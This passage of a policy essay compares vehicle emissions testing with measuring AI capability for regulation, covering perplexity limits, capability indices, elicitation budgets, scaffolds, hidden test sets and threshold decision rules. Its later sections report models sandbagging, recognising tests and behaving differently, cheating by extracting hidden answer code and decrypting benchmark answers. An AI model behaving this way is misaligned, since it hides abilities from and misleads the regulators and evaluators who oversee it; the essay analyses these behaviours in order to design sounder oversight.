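Authorities could check a manufacturer's NEDC figures, and the regulation expresses the outcome as a deviation factor, De, the fraction by which a figure was too low. If De exceeded 0.04 for any family of similar cars, the Commission multiplied the manufacturer's whole average by

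1 + Σ(Deᵢ × rᵢ) / Σrᵢ,

where rᵢ is the number of cars registered from family i and both sums cover only the families with a deviation factor. Suppose a check finds a De of 0.06 for a family of 50,000 cars and 0.01 for another of 150,000, and nobody checks the manufacturer's other 400,000 cars. The factor is 1 + (3,000 + 1,500)/200,000, or 1.0225, and an average of 100 g/km becomes 102.25. The unchecked cars go up by the same percentage as the rest, so a manufacturer could not limit the damage to the family that failed.

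### Converting a manufacturer's target

From 2021, the targets themselves had to be in WLTP terms. Regulation (EU) 2019/631 converts each manufacturer's target using its own results from 2020. Leaving aside an adjustment for the weight of the cars, the formula is

WLTP target = NEDC target × (average WLTP result / average NEDC result).

Suppose a manufacturer has an NEDC target of 95 g/km, and its cars average 100 g/km under NEDC and 120 g/km under WLTP. Its WLTP target is 95 × 120/100, or 114 g/km. The manufacturer was 5.3 percent over its NEDC target and, if its cars stay the same, will be over its WLTP target by the same percentage.

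However, the formula gave manufacturers a reason to declare high WLTP values in 2020. Manufacturers may declare more than they measured under WLTP, and the declared values did not count towards compliance that year. They did not raise the simulated NEDC figure either, because the simulation used the test results. If the manufacturer in the example had declared 126 instead of 120, its target would have become 119.7. It could then have declared the true 120 in 2021 and been 0.3 g/km over the target instead of 6. The penalty is 95 euros per car for each gram of excess, so this would have saved about 271 million euros on sales of 500,000 cars. The main deterrent was that several countries tax cars by their declared emissions, so a high value makes a car less attractive to buyers.

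The Commission closed part of this gap by making manufacturers report the values they had measured for cars registered in 2020, averaged over up to three tests. Under Regulation 2019/631, those measurements are used to calculate the baseline for the targets from 2025 on. If a manufacturer missed the deadline, the Commission applied the measurement for the lowest-emitting version in each family, where one existed, to every car in that family, so withholding data could only lower the baseline.

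A single ratio for all manufacturers would have been much harder to manipulate, but also less accurate. Suppose two companies exactly meet an NEDC target of 95, and their cars emit 15 and 25 percent more in the new test. With a common ratio of 1.2, both get a target of 114. The first company's cars average 109 and pass, while the second's average 119 and fail, although neither company has changed its cars. Individual ratios avoid this, but they rely on numbers that each company supplies.

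### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit on perplexity

AI regulators will need conversions of this kind whenever a harder benchmark replaces one that has become too easy, unless they find a measure that stays useful as models improve. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as such a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

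A language model gives a probability for each possible next token in a text. To measure perplexity, an evaluator takes text that the model has not seen in training and records the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

and the perplexity is e^L. Lower values mean better predictions. Because the measure describes the model after pre-training, before developers teach it to follow instructions or solve problems, it does not depend on prompts or scaffolds.

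GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had 0.91, and a more recent model has reached 0.76, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026). By the formula above, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the recent model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then.

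Training compute, the measure in current laws, shows much less of this progress. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which would put them below the thresholds in California and New York.

### Why two companies' losses are not comparable

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed shared measures but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The heights of the two companies' curves also cannot be compared, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

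Some text is easier to predict than other text. OpenAI used source code from its own systems, and code contains many predictable brackets and repeated names. A model would have a different loss on novels, just as a car has different emissions on a motorway and in a town. Since the code is private, Anthropic cannot run its models on it, and a regulator cannot check whether similar code was in the training data.

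The unit differs because each company has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* reports that GPT-5 models divide a 2,888-character file into 681 tokens, while the newest Claude tokenizer divides it into 1,178. If a GPT-5 model has a loss of 0.80 per token on this file, its total loss is 681 × 0.80, or 545. A Claude model that predicts the file equally well has the same total loss, but its loss per token is 545/1,178, or 0.46, which looks far better. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead gives both models the same loss, 0.19 per character.

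Even one company's curve can contain such a break. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that the company's graph may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small.

A common text and a common unit would solve both problems, and Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* shows that this is feasible. Ivanov measured 19 models with publicly available weights on the same web pages, code and other documents, all more recent than the models' training data, and adjusted for the tokenizers. The results hardly depended on the kind of text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared dataset for the leading companies.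 The dataset would have to be kept secret and replaced regularly, because a model trained on the text would predict it too well.

A limit on loss, though, gives developers a reason to make their models' predictions look worse. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but would find it much harder to challenge a training method that raised the loss slightly for an arguably legitimate reason.

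### Models with similar loss and different ability

After pre-training, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. This can greatly improve how well the model solves problems without changing the pre-trained model's loss. Kaplan's figures, as Faisal reports them, compare loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

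| Model | Pre-training loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

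CO2MPAS could convert WLTP results into NEDC results because both tests measure the same car's carbon dioxide, and engineers know how an engine responds to a different driving pattern. Loss cannot be converted into capability this way, because capability depends on training that happens after the loss is fixed. Ivanov estimates that, among his 19 models, the index score at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open-weight models improved. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a loss limit that corresponds to a score of 150 today would correspond to about 164 in two years.

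A limit might also speed up this shift. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or use the wait to find better training methods. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pre-training among the challenges for the proposal. Larsen and colleagues accept these objections but would still welcome the limit as one part of a broader agreement. That seems reasonable for a voluntary measure to slow progress, but a legal duty triggered only by loss would miss too many capable models.

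### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Kaplan would add a measure of capability after all training, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. The paper combines results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, although most models had results for only some of the benchmarks.

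The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which for a benchmark without lucky guesses can take the form

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should solve 73 percent of the easy benchmark and 27 percent of the hard one. A model with a capability of 160 should solve 95 percent and 73 percent. So if the first model scores 73 percent on the easy benchmark and the second scores 73 percent on the hard one, we can conclude that the second model's capability is 20 points higher, even though the two have never taken the same benchmark.

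The curve also shows why a nearly solved benchmark measures poorly. A one-point error moves the estimate of C by about 0.5 when the result is 73 percent, but by about 2.2 when it is 95 percent. The best models, which a law on advanced AI would cover, score in the middle range on the fewest tests, so the estimates of C for these models are the least certain.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 153.99 with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. The interval extends nearly twice as far above the score as below it, probably because few of the tests were hard enough to show what the model could not do. The whole interval lies above a threshold of 150, but a threshold of 153 would fall inside it and leave the classification in doubt. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models' scores are rising by 16.6 points a year,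 so the width of the interval equals about five months of progress.

The index could help the European Commission keep its compute threshold up to date. Ho and colleagues used their scale to estimate that the compute developers need to reach the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year. An older estimate, that efficiency doubles every nine months, implies a factor of only about 2.5. A fixed compute threshold may therefore go out of date much faster than the older estimate implies.

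As a legal measure, the index has the same weaknesses as other combined scores, and Ho and colleagues themselves call a single number for capability over-simplified. New data can also change an old model's score, because the method estimates all models and benchmarks together. A regulator could handle this as the Commission handled updates to CO2MPAS, by fixing the version for each decision and leaving earlier results valid.

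Anthropic also has its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, according to the summary page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Outsiders therefore cannot recalculate the 149 for o3 or assume that it means the same as 149 on Epoch AI's scale. To connect the two versions, someone would have to score the same models on both, as European authorities did when they recorded NEDC and WLTP values side by side.

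### What could serve as a shared reference

For more than a century, the reference for mass was a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris. Its mass was one kilogram by definition, so there was no way to check whether it was correct, but laboratories around the world could still use it to make their measurements agree. An AI model with fixed, publicly available weights could serve as a similar reference. Its true capability would remain unknown, but an international body could publish the score it should get on a given benchmark with a given scaffold.

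Evaluators would run the reference model before testing a new one. For example, a reference model with an agreed score of 40 percent might score 37 percent in one laboratory and 43 in another. If a new model then scores 50 percent in the first laboratory and 55 in the second, the raw scores differ by 5 points, but the new model's lead over the reference is 13 points in the first and 12 in the second. The laboratories evidently agree about the new model, and their setups account for most of the difference in raw scores. A laboratory that got 20 percent for the reference model would know that something had gone wrong before it reported any results.

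Testing a single reference model would not reveal every fault. A check with DeepSeek-V3, for example, would not have exposed the text limit that spoiled DeepSeek-R1's result. The reference set would need models that work in different ways, including some close to the legal threshold. It would also need new models as the tests became harder, since testing an old model that solves nothing cannot reveal a difference between laboratories.

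Each time a test is replaced, the chain of comparisons gains a link. If evaluators connect every new test to the previous one with an independent uncertainty of 2 index points, then after four replacements the uncertainty from the links alone is √4 × 2, or 4 points. Testing more models on both the old and the new benchmark would reduce this uncertainty, but a comparison over many generations of tests will still be less certain than a comparison between two current models. A threshold set relative to the current leaders, like the one in Article 51, therefore needs a shorter chain than one set at a fixed level of capability.

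Companies also have unreleased models. Kaplan proposes that independent auditors work inside the companies to verify measurements on these models. Auditors could run the reference models on the same equipment, which would link the unpublished results to a public scale.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 74* covers some of this work. It mentions the Union's directives on measuring instruments and weighing scales, and says that the Commission should work with bodies such as "metrology and benchmarking authorities" to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for AI, and collaborate with international partners who work on metrology for AI. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of such benchmarks and methods.

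These provisions do not establish an authority or a reference model, or set a maximum uncertainty. They apply to high-risk systems, such as AI for selecting job applicants, and Article 51 does not repeat them for general-purpose models. A delegated act adding a benchmark under Article 51(3) could partly fix this by naming a body to maintain the reference set and requiring providers to report results on both the old and new tests for a period. The Joint Research Centre would be an obvious candidate to maintain the set, since its staff ran the support desk for CO2MPAS.

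## Results that depend on the tester's effort or on the model knowing it is tested

Two laboratories' setups can agree on a shared reference model and still both be poor. If both laboratories give their models too little time or the wrong tools, the reference model and the new model will score below what they could do, and comparing the laboratories' results will not reveal it. The guard bands for zinc and speeding work because, once technicians have corrected for known effects, the remaining error is about as likely to raise a measurement as to lower it. But weak elicitation only lowers scores, so a low score may be only a lower bound on the model's ability.

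A measurement can also be wrong because the tested object behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars that did this, and European courts have since spent years deciding which designs the law forbids. Some AI models can also recognise tests, though they may not have been taught to.

### How much scores rise with more effort

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how a model's performance changes when an evaluator raises its budget, the number of tokens it may read and write while working on a task. Their main experiment covered six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Every model used the same simple scaffold, could submit answers repeatedly and made ten attempts at each task. The last column of the table shows the average gain per tenfold increase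 in the budget.

| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
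| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on Terminal-Bench is misleading because the budget rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. But increasing the budget more than 600-fold made almost no difference on HealthBench. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

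The gains also differed widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath, using only 12 of its problems. The scoring was also generous, since a task counted as solved if any submission was correct. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right. With this feedback, the larger budget added 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 8.3 without it. The higher figure is more relevant to someone writing an exploit, who can see whether it works, than to someone asking a medical question.

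Token budgets matter even more for long tasks. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks take more tokens, so a token limit prevents models from completing the longest tasks first. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a law set its threshold at 8 hours, the same model could be exempt when tested with 2.5 million tokens and have extra duties when tested with 50 million.

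Scaffolds have effects of a similar size. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks that require browsing and reading files. Each model was tested with three scaffolds: a simple loop of reasoning and action; a team of planner, worker and reviewer; and a plan written first and then carried out. On the harder questions, scores with the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

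The figure for Opus excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also had a different tool for reading web pages, so better planning may not explain the whole difference. The cause matters less to a regulator than to a scaffold designer, because a regulator wants to know how far a score can fall short for any reason. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

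An evaluator can also fine-tune the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a large model, can recover up to half of a performance gap. In *Bits That Count* (2026), a few bits of information from a single example were often enough to bring out much of what a model could already do. Anyone who has the weights can do this with few resources, so a test that relies only on prompts may greatly understate the risk from a stolen or openly released model.

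Sometimes the evaluator has made a mistake. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 percent on one of them, SecEval, because the program allowed too little room for its answers, and 81.4 percent once they had fixed this. Another benchmark's program stopped every answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break while still reasoning, so it submitted nothing, and correcting the fault raised its score by 85.9 points. An evaluator will probably investigate a score of 0.3 percent from a leading model, but could easily miss a setting that lowers a score by 10 points.

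### Repeat runs, corrections and larger budgets

Suppose a duty begins at a score of 50 percent. A model averages 58 percent with a good scaffold and 48 percent with the evaluator's scaffold, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For simplicity, assume the evaluator's runs average exactly 48 percent.

| Runs | Standard uncertainty | Calculated probability of being over 50 percent |
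|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.375 | less than one in a million |

Each extra run makes the evaluator more confident in the figure of 48 percent, which is correct for the model with this scaffold but too low for what people can do with a better one. Widening the interval to 48 ± 10 would include the true figure of 58, but also 38, which makes little sense if the model solved 48 percent of the tasks.

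The regulator might instead add a correction based on earlier models. In Starace's experiment, the gap between scaffolds averaged 11.5 points for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Adding this to Opus's score with its worst scaffold would still leave the score 16.5 points too low. For GPT-5.5, the same correction would be almost twice the gap.

A correction may also go out of date. AISI found that, among models released over the past year, time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks rose about 60 percent faster when it measured them with the larger budget. If horizons double every five months at the smaller budget, they double about every three months at the larger one, and the ratio between the two estimates doubles every

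5/0.6 = 8.3 months.

If the trend continues, a regulator who multiplies small-budget results by 7 today would have to multiply them by about 14 in eight months. Nobody knows whether it will continue, which is another reason to measure newer models at large budgets instead of correcting small-budget results.

A better approach is to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the rate of improvement at the largest budget B as

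g = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2,

and treat growth as weak if g is below 1 point per tenfold increase. This means that the last doubling must have added less than 0.3 points. If a model scores 40 percent with 5 million tokens and 41 percent with 10 million, g is 3.3, and the result is still a lower bound that a larger budget would probably raise.

A flat curve shows only that more tokens will not help in this setup. Qwen3.6's curve would have been flat and near zero on the benchmark that stopped at the first line break, so evaluators would need a varied set of reference models as well as the budget check.

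Evaluators also have to decide how much effort is enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a description of industry practice, recommends matching it to what the relevant adversaries could realistically manage. It also suggests leaving room for better techniques or treating results as valid for a limited time. That is sensible because, as *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) points out, people have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release. A law could set the budget in money instead of tokens. If it set the budget at 100 euros per task and the price of tokens halved, evaluators would have to use twice as many tokens.

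### Scores that are too high

A score is a lower bound only if the successes are real. METR (2026) found more cheating (exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy) by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the length of software task that the model completes half the time depends heavily on how it scores such attempts.

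| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting it as failure may make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Counting them as successes changes the measurand, because a model that finds hidden source code has shown some skill at getting around restrictions but has not shown that it can write the software. Skill at getting around restrictions may well worry a regulator too, so a legal test should report the two abilities separately.

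Contamination, where a model has already seen the answers or can find them during the test, has a similar effect. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes both answers leaked on the public web and cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. BrowseComp is meant to measure skill at finding obscure information online, and answers obtained in these ways are weak evidence of that skill.

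About 15 percent of the tasks in METR's software suite are public. In March, METR (2026) reported that leaving them out lowered the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 percent, though most models' results hardly changed. That would reduce the 12-hour estimate mentioned earlier to about 7 hours. High scores on one group of public tasks caused most of the difference. The model may have seen the answers or may be good at that kind of work, and the total score cannot show which.

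A regulator should therefore check for leaked answers and cheating before treating a high score as conclusive, and for weak elicitation before relying on a low one. Averaging a score that is too high with one that is too low would not give a reliable estimate, because there is no reason to expect the two errors to be equal.

### The Volkswagen software and the European ban

In September 2015 the United States Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test. The software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during the test but much less well on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American law allowed. Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide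 had such software.

The cars would have passed the laboratory test however many times it was repeated. The instruments were accurate, and no reasonable guard band would have covered a factor of 40. Researchers discovered the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads.

The 2007 European Union regulation that set the 80 mg/km limit already prohibited defeat devices. It defines a defeat device as any element of design that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter in order to change how the emission controls work, if the change makes them less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. Authorities do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive the testers. In December 2020 the European Court of Justice confirmed that software counts as an element of design.

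The regulation allows three exceptions. A device is lawful if it is necessary to protect the engine from damage or accident and to operate the vehicle safely, if it works only while the engine is starting, or if the official test procedures substantially include the conditions in which it works. Manufacturers have relied mostly on the engine protection exception. Many diesels reduce exhaust gas recirculation, a process that lowers nitrogen oxide emissions, when the air is cold. Manufacturers argued that full recirculation in the cold leaves deposits that clog the engine.

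The court interpreted this exception narrowly. In 2020 it excluded gradual clogging and ageing and accepted only immediate risks of damage that would make the car dangerous to drive. In July 2022 it considered an update Volkswagen had issued to remove the original software. With the update, recirculation worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. The court held that a device cannot qualify for the exception if it would have to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions, since the exception would then apply more often than the rule.

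The European Union has also increased its checks. Since 2016, manufacturers have had to tell the approval authority how their software changes the emission controls and explain why each change is necessary. They must also test samples of cars already in use. Under rules that took effect in September 2020, each member state has to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year. The European Commission can test vehicles itself and impose fines of up to 30,000 euros for each vehicle that breaks the rules.

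### Underperformance by developers and by models

A car with a defeat device and a model that is hiding an ability both look less harmful in a test than they are in use, although the car performs better in the test and the model performs worse. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and either the developer or the model can be responsible.

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider how a developer might lower its model's score under the study's scoring rule. The developer could train the model to do worse on all the tests, or only on the one where doing worse would lower the total most. It could also leave the model unchanged and elicit its abilities poorly. They expect reputation to discourage all of these, because customers will think a low-scoring model is a bad product.

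That deterrent is much weaker near the threshold. The model in the earlier example scored 1.09, and the threshold is 0.99. It would be exempt if it scored 3 points lower on the science test, which is about six of the 198 questions. Chance alone changes the result of a single run by about five questions. Few customers would notice the difference, and no statistical test could show that the developer had intended it.

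A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour without instruction from its developer. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested was almost absent from Chinese models until recently, then rose close to the level of American models within a few months. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models.

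These audits examine behaviour, so the 43 percent is not the share of capability scores that are wrong. cheema also objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, described as very tentative, in which a related model took forbidden shortcuts in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when told that it was in a test. The previous version's rate hardly changed. This experiment also measured conduct, but a model that behaves differently when told it is in a test could in principle answer difficult questions differently too.

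*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models did worse on tests that appeared to concern safety than on tests that appeared to measure only capability. These results are a reason to doubt low scores on tests of dangerous abilities in particular, but they don't show how much an evaluator should add to a score.

A ban on sandbagging could follow the definition of a defeat device and cover any feature of a model or its surrounding software that makes it less capable in an official test than in normal use under the same conditions. This definition does not depend on intent, so it could apply to behaviour that a model picked up in training. But violations would be harder to prove than they are for cars. Engineers can examine a car's software for the instruction that reduces recirculation, whereas they cannot find an equivalent instruction among a model's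 billions of parameters. A model may also perform better in use simply because it has a better scaffold.

Developers would probably ask for an exception for safeguards, much as carmakers did for engine protection. Many models refuse to answer dangerous questions, which lowers their scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. Refusals are desirable in normal use, but they hide an ability that a determined user may still reach. As a practical solution, the Frontier Model Forum describes keeping a version with fewer refusals for assessment only. OpenAI gave METR access to a similar version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A law could allow any safeguards but require developers to measure the model without them, so no exception would be needed.

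Fines make sense when a developer has deliberately lowered a score. When a developer discovers sandbagging in its own model, a duty to report it and repeat the assessment would be better than a fine, since the easiest way to avoid a fine would be not to look. METR considers it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI found and reported undesirable behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. It says it might worry more if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

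Checks on models in use would help detect both kinds of sandbagging, as well as honest under-elicitation. If customers regularly use a model to complete tasks it failed in its official test, the test result was too low. These checks provide much less information about rare and dangerous abilities than about general ability. A car emits exhaust on every journey, so a road test can measure it, but most users never ask a model to help with a cyberattack, and regulators would not want to wait for one.

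### Fixed procedures, hidden questions and the regulator's own test

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several ways to keep developers from gaming tests, though they do not discuss models that underperform unprompted. They recommend that the regulator give exact instructions for every test, and possibly a finished program that runs them all. For tests in which the model works as an agent, the scaffold should at least include tools for running commands, running Python code and editing files. They argue that the scaffold need not be the best available, because the regulator only wants to compare models with one another.

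The results from GAIA weaken that argument. If the regulator chose the scaffold that suits Claude Opus 4.7 least, Opus would lose 28 points from its best result, while GPT-5.5 would lose at most 6, so the comparison between them would shift by at least 22 points. Berriche and colleagues similarly found that nine of ten models moved three or more places on at least one benchmark when all the models were run under standard conditions.

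Fixed procedures are still easy to write into law, and they would stop a provider from choosing a weak setup. The procedure could allow several scaffolds and count the best result. It could also require evaluators to raise the budget until the last doubling adds less than 0.3 points, up to a maximum cost. These details belong in an annex that the European Commission can update, since Hobbhahn and colleagues expect to revise them every six months.

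The second proposed measure is a hidden test set. Providers need public questions to test their own models, but the authority could keep similar questions secret and compare a model's scores on the two sets. A much higher score on the public questions would suggest contamination, and a much lower one would suggest that the developer had trained the model to fail them. The comparison is weak when the sets are small. With 198 questions in each set and a score of about 45 percent, the two results must differ by about 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 2,000 questions in each, a difference of about 3 points is enough.

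The law could authorise hidden tests and specify how large they must be and who may see them. The authority would first have to try the hidden and public questions on other models to check that they are equally hard. It would also have to run the model on computers that the provider cannot monitor, or the hidden questions would not stay secret for long. Hidden questions would do little about a model that recognises tests by their general style, because it could recognise the hidden ones too.

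The most useful measure gives precedence to the regulator's result if, in Hobbhahn and colleagues' wording, the regulator gets "substantially better performance with the same methods" that the provider said it had used. This would catch a provider that misreports its results or secretly makes a poor attempt, but not one that openly uses a weak scaffold. In the earlier example, a provider reports 48 percent, and the regulator gets 48 percent by the same method and 58 percent by a better one. Under the proposed wording, the 48 percent would stand and the model would be exempt.

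A law should therefore drop the condition about the same methods. It could give precedence to any higher result the regulator gets with tools and a budget that the relevant users could also obtain. The provider should receive the full records to check whether the model found leaked answers or cheated. The law should also define "substantially" with a number. If each result has a standard uncertainty of 1.5 points, a difference of more than 3.5 points would arise by chance less than one time in 20.

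This rule would also improve the provider's own testing. As long as the Commission has the staff to test the model itself, a provider gains little from submitting a result that the Commission could easily beat.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also want to forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. They would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to detect violations. The law should ban deliberately lowering a score even if small violations are hard to prove, because the ban would give employees something definite to report. As with emission controls, the law could also require providers to disclose every measure they know will reduce the model's performance in a test, and to supply a version of the model without those measures.

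No procedure can rule out that a model is hiding an ability, so the law would do better to specify what happens when a model shows signs of knowing it is being tested. If the records suggest that the model recognised the test and held back, the assessment should count as incomplete, however many runs the evaluator has averaged. Even without such signs, a result below the threshold should expire after a fixed period, such as the six months between revisions of the tests. The provider would then have to repeat the assessment with the scaffolds and budgets that had since become common, even if it had not changed the model.

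## Who should bear the doubt when a score triggers a duty

Even an honest and thorough assessment can leave it unclear whether a model is above a threshold. In March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the result as at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

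Suppose a law places a duty on the developer of any model with a time horizon above 12 hours. The three decision rules from metrology then give these results.

| Rule | When the duty applies | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison (shared risk) | The estimate is above 12 hours | Duty, because 16 is above 12 |
| Proof of exceedance (guarded rejection) | The whole interval is above 12 hours | No duty, because 8.5 is below 12 |
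| Proof of being below (guarded acceptance) | Any part of the interval is above 12 hours | Duty, because 55 is above 12 |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how such an estimate is made. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. But only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more, so METR has little evidence about where the curve crosses 50 percent for the best models, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model's estimate is "at least 16 hours" and the threshold is 20 hours, direct comparison can't show whether the model has reached the threshold.

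The probability that the true horizon is above 12 hours is about 81 percent, if 16 hours is the median and each half of the interval is half of a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation below the estimate is then ln(16/8.5)/1.96, or 0.323, and the probability is Φ(ln(16/12)/0.323). A single curve fitted to both ends of the interval gives 89 percent. The model is probably over the threshold, but neither estimate would satisfy a court that required 95 percent confidence.

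The leading models soon improved enough that the choice of rule no longer affected the result. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the interval around 27 hours has the same proportions as the one for Mythos Preview, its lower end is 14 hours, and all three rules impose the duty.

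Kinniment and colleagues also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, so the difference between the rules can be expressed in time. If the uncertainty keeps the same proportions, a developer can prove that its model is below 12 hours only if the estimate is below 12 × 16/55, or 3.5 hours. A regulator can prove that a model is above 12 hours only if the estimate is above 12 × 16/8.5, or 22.6 hours. At that doubling rate, the leading models would take almost ten months to get from 3.5 to 22.6 hours. A law that required developers to prove their models were below the limit would reach the leading models about six months before they passed 12 hours, while a law that required regulators to prove the models were above it would reach them about three months afterwards.

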